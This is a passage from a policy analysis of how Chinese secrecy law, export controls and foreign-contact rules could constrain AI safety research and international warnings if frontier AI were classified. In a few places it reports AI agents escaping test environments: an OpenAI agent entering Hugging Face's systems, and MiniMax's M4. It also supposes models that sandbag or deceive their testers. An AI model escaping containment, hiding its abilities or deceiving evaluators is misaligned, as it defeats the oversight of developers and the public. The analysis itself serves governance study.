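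## Contact with foreign colleagues

Chinese AI safety researchers may talk to foreigners about unclassified work, and many do. Under the secrecy rules, nobody may pass on a state secret without approval, and people who hold secrets must report foreign exchanges in advance even if they plan to discuss only public research. Researchers who give sensitive but unclassified material to a foreign party can also face legal trouble under the Counter-espionage Law.

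### Rules on exchange

Article 29 of the State Secrets Law bans secrets in private communications, including conversation, so it covers mentioning a secret over dinner at a conference. The Chinese government's 2015 rules on scientific secrets cover open lectures, joint research, study visits and exhibitions (Article 30).

Secret-related personnel must also report to their employer's science secrecy office before joining a scientific exchange with foreigners (Article 29 of the 2015 rules). The article sets no notice period and does not state whether the office can refuse. In practice, the employer can still stop the exchange by withholding clearance at secrecy review or, for a trip abroad, by giving a negative opinion on exit approval.

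A ministry that wants to share a secret with foreigners can do so. Article 32 sets out who must approve it.

| Level | Who must approve giving it to a foreign party |
|---|---|
| Top secret | Barred in principle; if sharing is unavoidable, the responsible central department must agree and the national science authority must then approve |
| Highly secret | The responsible central department |
| Secret | The responsible central or provincial department |

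The foreign party must sign a secrecy agreement. The approving department then has ten working days to file the decision with the science authority, but it has no deadline for making the decision.

Article 37 of China's State Secrets Law treats organisations that foreigners have set up in China like those abroad, so sharing a secret with a foreign AI company's Beijing office also needs approval. Under Article 35 of the 2015 rules, so does joint work in China between the holder of a classified result and a foreign-invested company.

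In principle, classified science projects may not employ foreigners. An organisation that really needs one must apply for approval (Article 34). If a Tsinghua laboratory's project became classified, the laboratory could therefore lose a British postdoc as well as its foreign visitors.

Under Article 45 of the Chinese government's implementing regulation, the organiser of a meeting about state secrets must set a classification level, limit who attends, check their identities and use an approved venue. Online meetings must also comply with secrecy standards, and an ordinary video call with a laboratory in London would not satisfy them.

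### The reminder system

Employers whose foreign exchanges involve secret matters must also run a system of reminders and registration. The Chinese government's text is undated and may have changed, but it shows how the duty to report can work from day to day.

While processing exit approval for a trip abroad, the personnel or foreign affairs office gives the traveller a code of conduct and has them sign an undertaking to keep secrets and fill in a registration form. Frequent travellers need only one reminder a year.

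Before an exchange inside China, the researcher reports it to the employer and fills in the form. The employer then reminds them of the code and records the reminder. This procedure covers any conference, lecture, joint project or consultation involving foreign organisations or individuals. A researcher with a secret-related post would have to report a workshop in Beijing if two of the speakers came from Oxford, even if the talks were about published papers.

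The code of conduct is mostly about physical and conversational habits:

- Do not take classified material to an exchange, including on a laptop, without approval. Top secret material may never go.
- Do not discuss secrets in a venue that the foreign side provides.
- Do not send secrets through unprotected communications.
- If classified material is in danger abroad, destroy it at once and tell the employer.

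These rules allow a careful researcher to discuss public work. They mainly add paperwork and a lasting record of who met whom, which may be enough to discourage casual meetings. That would also be a problem for AI safety, where researchers often learn of a new failure in a model through quick messages between people who know each other. The rules don't require this paperwork from a safety researcher without a secret-related post, though an employer can.

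### Scientists' dialogues and joint work

The best-known unofficial channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The computer scientists Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley started it in October 2023 with Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The group has met five times. Its July 2025 meeting in Shanghai dealt with misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

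The scientists who met in London in 2026 issued a more urgent statement, warning that people with very little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year and that biological misuse would follow soon after. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and build the capacity to test them, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

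Most of this could continue under classification. The scientists could defend a statement of general principles, and even a forecast like the one in London, using published research. But the participants might lose their freedom to attend. If Yao or Zhang took a secret-related post in a state programme, he would have to report each dialogue in advance and get exit approval for those abroad. His foreign colleagues would also have to wonder what he was leaving out. A scientist who has seen a secret model fail cannot say so, and may struggle to argue convincingly that such failures are likely without drawing on what he knows.

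In 2024 Yao, Zhang and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in *Science*, with Bengio and other Western researchers. A newer network, AIR Net, opened in 2025 with a joint statement by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. It is too early to judge what research the network will produce.

Joint experiments on open-weight models could continue under a classified programme. A joint study of the secret model would need approval under Article 32, which seems very unlikely without a formal agreement between governments.

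The loss could matter in an emergency. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy cites reports that an OpenAI agent escaped during testing and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that people eventually brought it under control with the help of an open Chinese model from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Whatever the details, nobody outside China could have used a classified model this way.

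The International AI Safety Report would continue with less information if the best Chinese models were secret. According to China Daily, the 2026 edition estimated that Chinese open-weight models had cut the gap with the leading closed models to less than a year in some cases. It also described China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. A Chinese nominee could still explain policies like these, but the estimate of the gap would become much less reliable.

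Contact with foreigners helped create China's AI safety network. The Carnegie Endowment traces CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese scientists who grew concerned about AI risks in the late 2010s. Some prominent Chinese figures later attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain or signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. One signatory, Yi Zeng, also told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Chinese scientists can evidently give stark warnings abroad as long as they speak in general terms.

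CnAISDA is the obvious body to send approved delegates if the government restricts other contact. Because it is a coalition, the government could let members with no classified work continue to meet foreigners while keeping the others at home. Foreign testers would then meet people who are free to talk but may know little about the most capable models.

"Track-two" dialogues, in which academics and former officials discuss policy without negotiating for their governments, already work with this limitation. The Tsinghua centre and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, held four meetings between Chinese and European experts from 2024 to 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, an American participant in a similar US-China dialogue that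 has lasted seven years. Dialogues about national security do not require anyone to reveal secrets, so they should survive classification better than technical collaboration.

Big public summits are the safest channel and probably the least useful for warnings. Xi Jinping gave the keynote address at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). The chair's statement called for more international cooperation and highlighted open-source development, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). The statement's wording could be the same whether or not there was a classified programme.

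### Talks between governments

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, China and the United States agreed to a new round of AI safety talks. The first took place in September under their existing mechanism for trade consultations, according to a spokesman for China's commerce ministry. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

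Later that month Xi and President Trump agreed to set up such a channel and hold a separate AI dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to include exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

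The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is less specific. According to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a Xinhua report, Xi called for more coordination on AI security risks and for AI to remain under human control. As of early December, there seem to be no reports that the planned November dialogue took place.

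Government channels are the most likely to stay open if research is classified, because the government can approve what its own delegates disclose. But the secrecy rules could slow these channels down in an emergency. If a highly secret Chinese model escaped from its test environment and started attacking networks abroad, a useful alert would describe what the model can do and how to recognise it, and those details would probably be secret. Under Article 32, the responsible central department would have to approve the disclosure and the Americans would have to sign a secrecy agreement. The 2015 rules contain no faster procedure for emergencies. Officials could solve this by agreeing in advance on a standard alert and who may send it, and the two governments may already be working on something like that.

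A public announcement might be legally simpler than a private alert. Under Article 20 of the State Secrets Law, if an organisation decides to publish something it classified in the course of its own work, official publication ends its secrecy.

Official talks can also create new secrets, since China can classify information it has promised another country to keep confidential. If American officials shared a list of weaknesses in an American model on condition that China keep it confidential, a Chinese safety researcher who helped assess the list might be unable to publish related work.

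American supporters of the US-China AI talks have given Chinese secrecy officials a reason to be wary. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials see the talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument to make to sceptics in Washington, but it could also support the view in Beijing that any technical delegate who speaks frankly is giving away intelligence.

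The Tsinghua centre suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as which kinds of infrastructure to protect and a voluntary list of unacceptable cyber activities. It argues that experts have already discussed many of the technical questions and that the main obstacle is political. This argument is persuasive for general rules of conduct but less so for testing, where the two sides would eventually have to compare results from models that neither wants to reveal.

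### Has contact already declined?

Surveys and publication records show that political pressure can discourage contact between researchers, but the better-known studies do not isolate the effect of Chinese secrecy law.

The closest evidence on the Chinese side concerns foreign scholars of China. The American political scientists Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed more than 500 of them in 2018 for *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2020). About 9% reported that Chinese authorities had called them in for an interview, known as being "taken for tea", in the previous ten years. Around 5% reported difficulty getting a visa, and 26% of those who used archives had been refused access. Most respondents thought self-censorship was a problem in their field.

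These figures show that direct repression was fairly uncommon but worry about it was widespread. However, the survey predates the 2023 Counter-espionage Law by five years and mostly covered social scientists and historians, who study more politically sensitive subjects than a typical AI paper covers. It did not ask Chinese scientists what they avoid telling foreigners, and a survey that did would probably get cautious answers.

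The evidence of harm from American policy is stronger. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to prosecutions of several academics, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating grant holders with undisclosed links to China. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 university researchers of Chinese origin in the United States for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023) and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022, while the survey was under way.

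In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Ruixue Jia and colleagues used publication records instead of opinions to compare American biomedical scientists who had worked with colleagues in China to those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the NIH investigations began, the first group's output fell relative to the second's. This design better separates the effect of the investigations from a general decline in international work, although other US–China tensions could have contributed.

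Other American restrictions could reduce contact in ways that look like Chinese secrecy from outside:

- **Visas.** In 2020 the United States barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to China's military-civil fusion programme.
- **Sanctions.** In March 2025 it put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had co-hosted the 2024 IDAIS meeting, on a list of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. This does not ban conversation or published research, but a cautious American university might avoid both.
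- **Publishing.** In 2019 the IEEE, an engineering association that runs many conferences and journals, stopped employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers because of American sanctions. It reversed the decision within days.

ChinaFile's *Can the U.S. Find a Balance between Scientific Openness and Security?* (2025) accepts that there are good reasons for some American restrictions, but argues that real Chinese espionage should not lead to the persecution of innocent scientists. It also lists Chinese researchers' complaints about working in China, including online censorship, which makes foreign research harder to reach and is unrelated to state secrets.

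Comparing contact with Americans and Europeans could help separate these causes. Chinese exit controls could explain why a Chinese researcher misses a workshop in Paris, but American visa rules could not. If joint AI safety work with Americans fell sharply while work with Europeans held steady, the more likely cause would be American policy or the rivalry between the two countries. If both fell, Chinese policy would be a more likely cause, particularly if most of the fall was among researchers close to state projects.

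### Soviet scientists at Pugwash

The Pugwash conferences are the best-known test of whether scientists from a secretive state can exchange useful warnings with foreigners. At the first conference, held in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957, 22 scientists discussed the danger of nuclear weapons. They included three from the Soviet Union and the Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan. China stopped taking part after 1960 and did not return until the mid-1980s, which shows how quickly a government can close such a channel.

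Supporters point to a 1962 conference in London, where American and Soviet scientists proposed using sealed automatic seismic stations to detect secret underground nuclear tests. Within months, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a December letter to President Kennedy. The proposal had little practical effect, though, because the two sides could not agree on inspections and their 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

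The second result concerned missile defence. In the 1960s American scientists argued at Pugwash and in related meetings that defences against nuclear missiles would worsen the arms race because each side would build more missiles to overcome them. Soviet participants and their government at first disagreed. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. Matthew Evangelista, an American political scientist, argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contact between scientists helped to change Soviet policy. Cost and technical difficulty also gave Soviet leaders good reasons to accept limits, so it is hard to know how much the scientists contributed.

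Critics objected that the Soviet delegates spoke for their government. The Soviet authorities decided who could attend, and the delegates usually defended official positions. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee published a staff analysis that treated the conferences largely as an opportunity for Soviet propaganda. The criticism is partly fair, because a delegate who could not contradict Moscow was a poor source of bad news about Soviet weapons. But the delegates' closeness to the government also made them useful, because they could take a foreign argument home to people with power.

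The successes that supporters cite were therefore mostly proposals and arguments that needed no secret facts. The discussions lacked the views of scientists such as Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb. In 1967 he wrote privately to the Soviet leadership in favour of limits on missile defence and asked to publish an article on the subject, but the authorities refused. He agreed with the American scientists and was better placed than most Pugwash delegates to judge the danger, but the Americans did not hear this from him at the time.

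A Chinese delegate from a classified AI programme would probably be in a similar position. At a meeting in Geneva, the delegate could learn of a new way to detect sandbagging, then persuade a ministry in Beijing to use it, which would make the trip well worthwhile. But if the test showed that the secret model was hiding its abilities, the foreign scientists who suggested it would learn this only if the ministry chose to tell them.

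## Whether China would classify frontier AI, and safety research with it

Most of the effects on publishing, warnings and foreign contact would follow only if China classified its AI work, which it may never do. The argument that safety research would suffer has three premises:

1. If the state led a push to build advanced AI, it would classify the most advanced work.
2. Safety research would fall inside the classified area, because it needs access to the same models.
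3. Officials and employers would apply the secrecy rules strictly to those researchers.

Independent safety research in China would therefore shrink. "Independent" means that researchers choose their own questions and can publish the answers without permission from a developer or the state.

There seems to be no public evidence of a state-led programme to build frontier AI. Private companies train most of China's leading models, although the state is buying stakes in some of these companies. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned and say its valuation rests partly on the expectation of long-term state support.

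### Tighter controls in 2026

According to Reuters, Chinese officials and AI companies held talks in mid-2026 about limiting overseas access to both closed and more open models, including unreleased ones. Two sources said the limits might apply only to future models. In May, a roundtable of Chinese legal experts had proposed three tiers of control. Developers of basic open-source tools would only file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive frontier models would be withheld from public release or kept inside China. The proposal came from scholars, but an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of it.

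On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding AI technologies to the export catalogue. Their notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), also required exporters to register certain transfers of these technologies from that day, giving the recipient, country and intended use. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

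Two other entries could affect safety researchers directly. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and restrict exports of AI-assisted methods for finding software flaws, according to the Chinese government. Researchers who test whether a model can hack may use both kinds of tools and could have trouble sharing them with a foreign institute.

An export control, however, is much narrower than classification. It keeps technology from foreigners but leaves Chinese researchers free to study it and discuss it with each other, whereas classification would keep it from nearly everyone, including most Chinese safety researchers. Almost all of the tightening in 2026, including the travel curbs, was meant to stop technology from leaving the country. These measures show that officials see frontier AI as a strategic asset, but they are weaker evidence that officials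 would classify it.

### Continued open releases

The October draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source releases and joint research using foreign resources would get near-automatic licences. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available to download at about the same time, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

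Xi Jinping encouraged open source in only one line of his July speech in Shanghai. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, points out that a 2023 policy document contained a very similar line, and had expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed to open source. Xi closed with a proverb about adapting to change and a call for measures against loss of control.

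China's economic policy is a better reason to expect openness. Under its AI Plus initiative, the government wants businesses and public services of all kinds to use AI. An August 2025 State Council document set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Factories and hospitals cannot adopt a model that their staff may not know about. Chinese developers also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, according to Graylin. But most businesses don't need the most capable models, so the government could classify those and still spread slightly weaker ones through the economy.

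Analysts disagree about how long the open releases will last. Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI governance and wrote part of the report by Graylin and colleagues, thinks Beijing has little incentive to impose a blanket ban, because it has usually preferred narrow ones. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, believes China is not ready to abandon open source but expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish.

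Others are more doubtful. Mark Witzke, a scholar at the University of California San Diego, thinks China may decide that open models with abilities like those of Anthropic's Mythos, which Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability, are too dangerous to release (Shen 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). Graylin considers the consensus for open models less durable than Chinese laboratories believe. The laboratories' leaders said the government had not pressed them to close their models, even as the press reported that officials were considering restrictions. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is letting the releases continue while making clear that it can stop them.

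Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided, which is probably the best-supported view. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would cause a clampdown, because the authorities already monitor the domestic internet closely and the most capable models need very expensive hardware. A cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible trigger. MiniMax's disclosure that its M4 model had escaped from a test environment suggests that this concern is no longer remote, although the company was still able to make the incident public.

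### What state leadership would change

These policies apply to companies' products, and officials could classify a state-directed, state-funded programme as soon as they approved it.

China has not always kept state-led research secret, though. In 1965, while its weapons scientists worked in isolation, its biochemists completed a state-organised project to synthesise insulin and published the result. By 2021, China had also built supercomputers that foreign experts believed to be among the fastest in the world, but it did not enter them in the TOP500, the main international ranking. The state still let a Chinese team publish research done on one of these strategic machines, and the team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing.

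Computing hardware is another obstacle to classification. Graylin reports that Chinese companies still train frontier models largely on advanced foreign chips, accessed through partners abroad. The secrecy rules would make it very hard to train a highly secret model in a rented data centre in Southeast Asia, so a classified programme would need domestic chips. Huawei's Atlas 950 system, which links up to 8,192 processors, may eventually be good enough. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, expects its earliest users to include state-backed cloud companies and laboratories that need entirely Chinese equipment. Until such systems prove reliable, classifying frontier training would probably slow it down.

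A state-led programme would probably still classify some of its work, especially anything with a military use, but the evidence does not support the claim that all frontier AI in China would become secret.

### Safety research that needs unreleased models

Triolo argues that evaluating a frontier model takes much more than sending it questions, because researchers need to see its internal activity, its architecture, and copies saved at different stages of training. This supports the claim that classifying frontier models would also make safety research classified, but only for some kinds of research.

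| Research | What it needs | If frontier models became secret |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, standards and policy | Usually no model | Could mostly continue |
| Interpretability, detecting deception, attacks on safeguards | A fairly capable model with published weights | Could continue on open-weight models |
| How bad behaviour develops during training | Copies saved during training | Could continue on smaller models that researchers train themselves |
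| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | The unreleased model | Only people with approved access could do it |
| Investigating an accident inside the programme | The model and its records | Only people with approved access could do it |

Outside researchers can already rarely do the last two kinds of work. Triolo finds little public evidence that even Shanghai AI Laboratory has legal authority to demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Classification would therefore at first take little access away from universities.

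They would lose more later if the best models were no longer released publicly. A university team could keep studying GLM-5.3, but by 2029 the team's findings might reveal little about a secret model three years newer. American models would not easily replace the missing Chinese ones because, as Webster observes, American companies keep even their older models closed.

How soon this became a serious problem would depend on the research. A method for tracing how a model stores facts might work for many generations of models, whereas some kinds of deception may appear only in models more capable than any public one. Most Chinese safety papers could probably still be written and published if frontier AI were classified. But testing before release is the work most likely to become classified, and also the most likely to reveal a danger in time to stop it.

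### If only some projects were secret

The draft export catalogue suggests one possible limit, which is to classify only military systems and models trained on sensitive government data. Some of these systems are presumably secret already. Under that limit, most safety researchers would notice little change. The main exceptions would be researchers at universities and companies with defence contracts.

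China could also classify the state's largest training projects, which would matter more. Companies could still sell and release weaker models, and universities could study them, so China could keep both AI Plus and its reputation for openness. But outsiders could not examine the models that most needed scrutiny.

Keeping secret and open work apart would also be difficult. Graylin and colleagues describe Shanghai AI Laboratory as a model developer, a state-supported research institution, a commercial operation and a potential tester of other companies' models. If one of its teams joined a classified project, managers might find it simpler to strictly review every paper from the laboratory. Staff who had held secret-related posts would remain under restrictions when they moved to open work.

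A secret project would also compete with open research for staff. China has few people who can test frontier models well, so a project that recruited 50 of them could noticeably weaken open research even if the secrecy rules applied to no one else. The government could reduce these effects by giving the open work separate staff, computers and reviewers, but that would cost money and require managers to accept some risk of leaks.

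### Yu Min and the weapons programme

China's best-known precedent for a secret, state-led technology programme is "Two Bombs, One Satellite", which produced an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970.

Yu Min was a theoretical physicist who had published on the structure of atomic nuclei. In January 1961 Qian Sanqiang, the head of his institute, asked him to work on the theory of the hydrogen bomb. Yu agreed, gave up his open research and could not tell his family what he was doing. In late 1965 he took a group to Shanghai to use a computer, and in about three months they worked out the main principles of the bomb that China tested in June 1967. The government kept his role secret until 1988. In January 2015 it gave him the country's highest science award.

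Other scientists disappeared from public view for similarly long periods. Wang Ganchang, who had helped discover a new subatomic particle at an international laboratory near Moscow, took the name Wang Jing in 1961 and used it for 17 years. Deng Jiaxian joined the weapons programme in 1958, but Chinese newspapers did not describe his work until June 1986, a month before he died.

These cases show that the Chinese state can keep leading scientists out of open research for decades. They show less about how the scientists felt, because official accounts present their anonymity as a patriotic sacrifice. The harsh politics of the period also make it hard to isolate the effect of secrecy. In 1968, for example, during the Cultural Revolution, a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, a missile-materials specialist who had trained in Britain.

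Strict secrecy did not stop the programme from employing people with foreign backgrounds. Of the 23 scientists the government honoured in 1999 for their work on it, 21 had studied abroad. A modern AI programme might likewise relax its vetting for people it badly needed, although current rules on foreign residence and contacts would give cautious managers a reason to refuse them.

### A programme built on private companies

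An AI programme would begin with far less control over its people. Yu and his colleagues worked for state institutes that could assign them to a project and move them across the country. An engineer at a private developer can resign, though a post-employment secrecy period may limit which jobs they can take. Many such engineers are well known, and some founders are famous, so people would notice if they disappeared into a secret institute.

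Much of the knowledge is already public too. In 1961 very few people in China understood how a hydrogen bomb might work. Thousands of engineers now know how to train a language model, and anyone can download some of the trained models. Officials could keep new methods and the most capable models secret, but not the whole field.

Private companies also have commercial reasons to resist classification. Graylin reports that central and local governments want shares in start-ups, but that companies planning to expand abroad often object because state ownership can put off foreign customers. Classified work would put those customers off further. A company might move it to a separate subsidiary, which would also keep the secrecy rules from applying to the rest of its staff.

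The rules would therefore probably be less severe than those that kept Yu anonymous for 27 years. A few employees might hold secret-related posts, while many more would probably need approval to travel and have their papers reviewed. It is unclear whether the rules would be stricter for safety researchers than for other engineers. Safety researchers tend to have more foreign contacts, which would worry a secrecy office, but they often know less about how to build a model.

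### Safety research in secret

A government that wants AI systems it can control has good reason to pay for safety research and protect the people who do it, even inside a secret programme. This is the strongest reply to the argument, because someone who makes it can accept all three premises and still expect safety research as a whole to grow.

There is some evidence for this. In July Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote for DigiChina that Chinese leaders are taking AI safety meaningfully more seriously now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier. The commerce ministry also cited human control as one reason for the October export rules. Shanghai AI Laboratory already runs a state-supported safety programme, AI45, which includes interpretability. Researchers in a classified programme could get access to unreleased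 models, training records and computing power that most universities lack.

However, "control" can mean several things. Sheehan explains that Chinese officials have used "controllable" for the state's power over technology as well as for human control of AI. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators said that safety in practice meant security and control of information. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says it is unclear whether the talk of restricting models reflects worry about misaligned AI or about leaking know-how. A secret programme could spend heavily on keeping its model politically obedient and safe from theft, and very little on checking whether the model deceives its testers.

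The reply also does not explain who would make the programme act on bad results. The American nuclear weapons programme funded serious safety research in secret, much of it at Sandia National Laboratories. In 1974 a Sandia executive, Glenn Fowler, warned the government that it should fix or retire older weapons that might detonate in an accident. Many of them stayed in service for years, as Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) describes. In 1990 the Pentagon took one type of nuclear missile off bombers on alert, but only after the heads of the weapons laboratories raised concerns with Congress and newspapers reported the danger.

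A Chinese programme would have no free press or opposition legislators to apply that pressure. It could create an independent testing body with the power to stop a release, but Triolo does not think China has given any institution this role yet.

Keeping safety research secret would also limit who benefits from it. A secret method for detecting deception would not help a hospital in Brazil that runs an open Chinese model, or stop another developer from repeating a mistake. The government could choose to release some methods. In 1962 a Pentagon official publicly described the electronic locks that the United States was adding to its nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt them. Beijing might likewise publish a general method, but it would be much less likely to publish the test results showing why its own model needed it.
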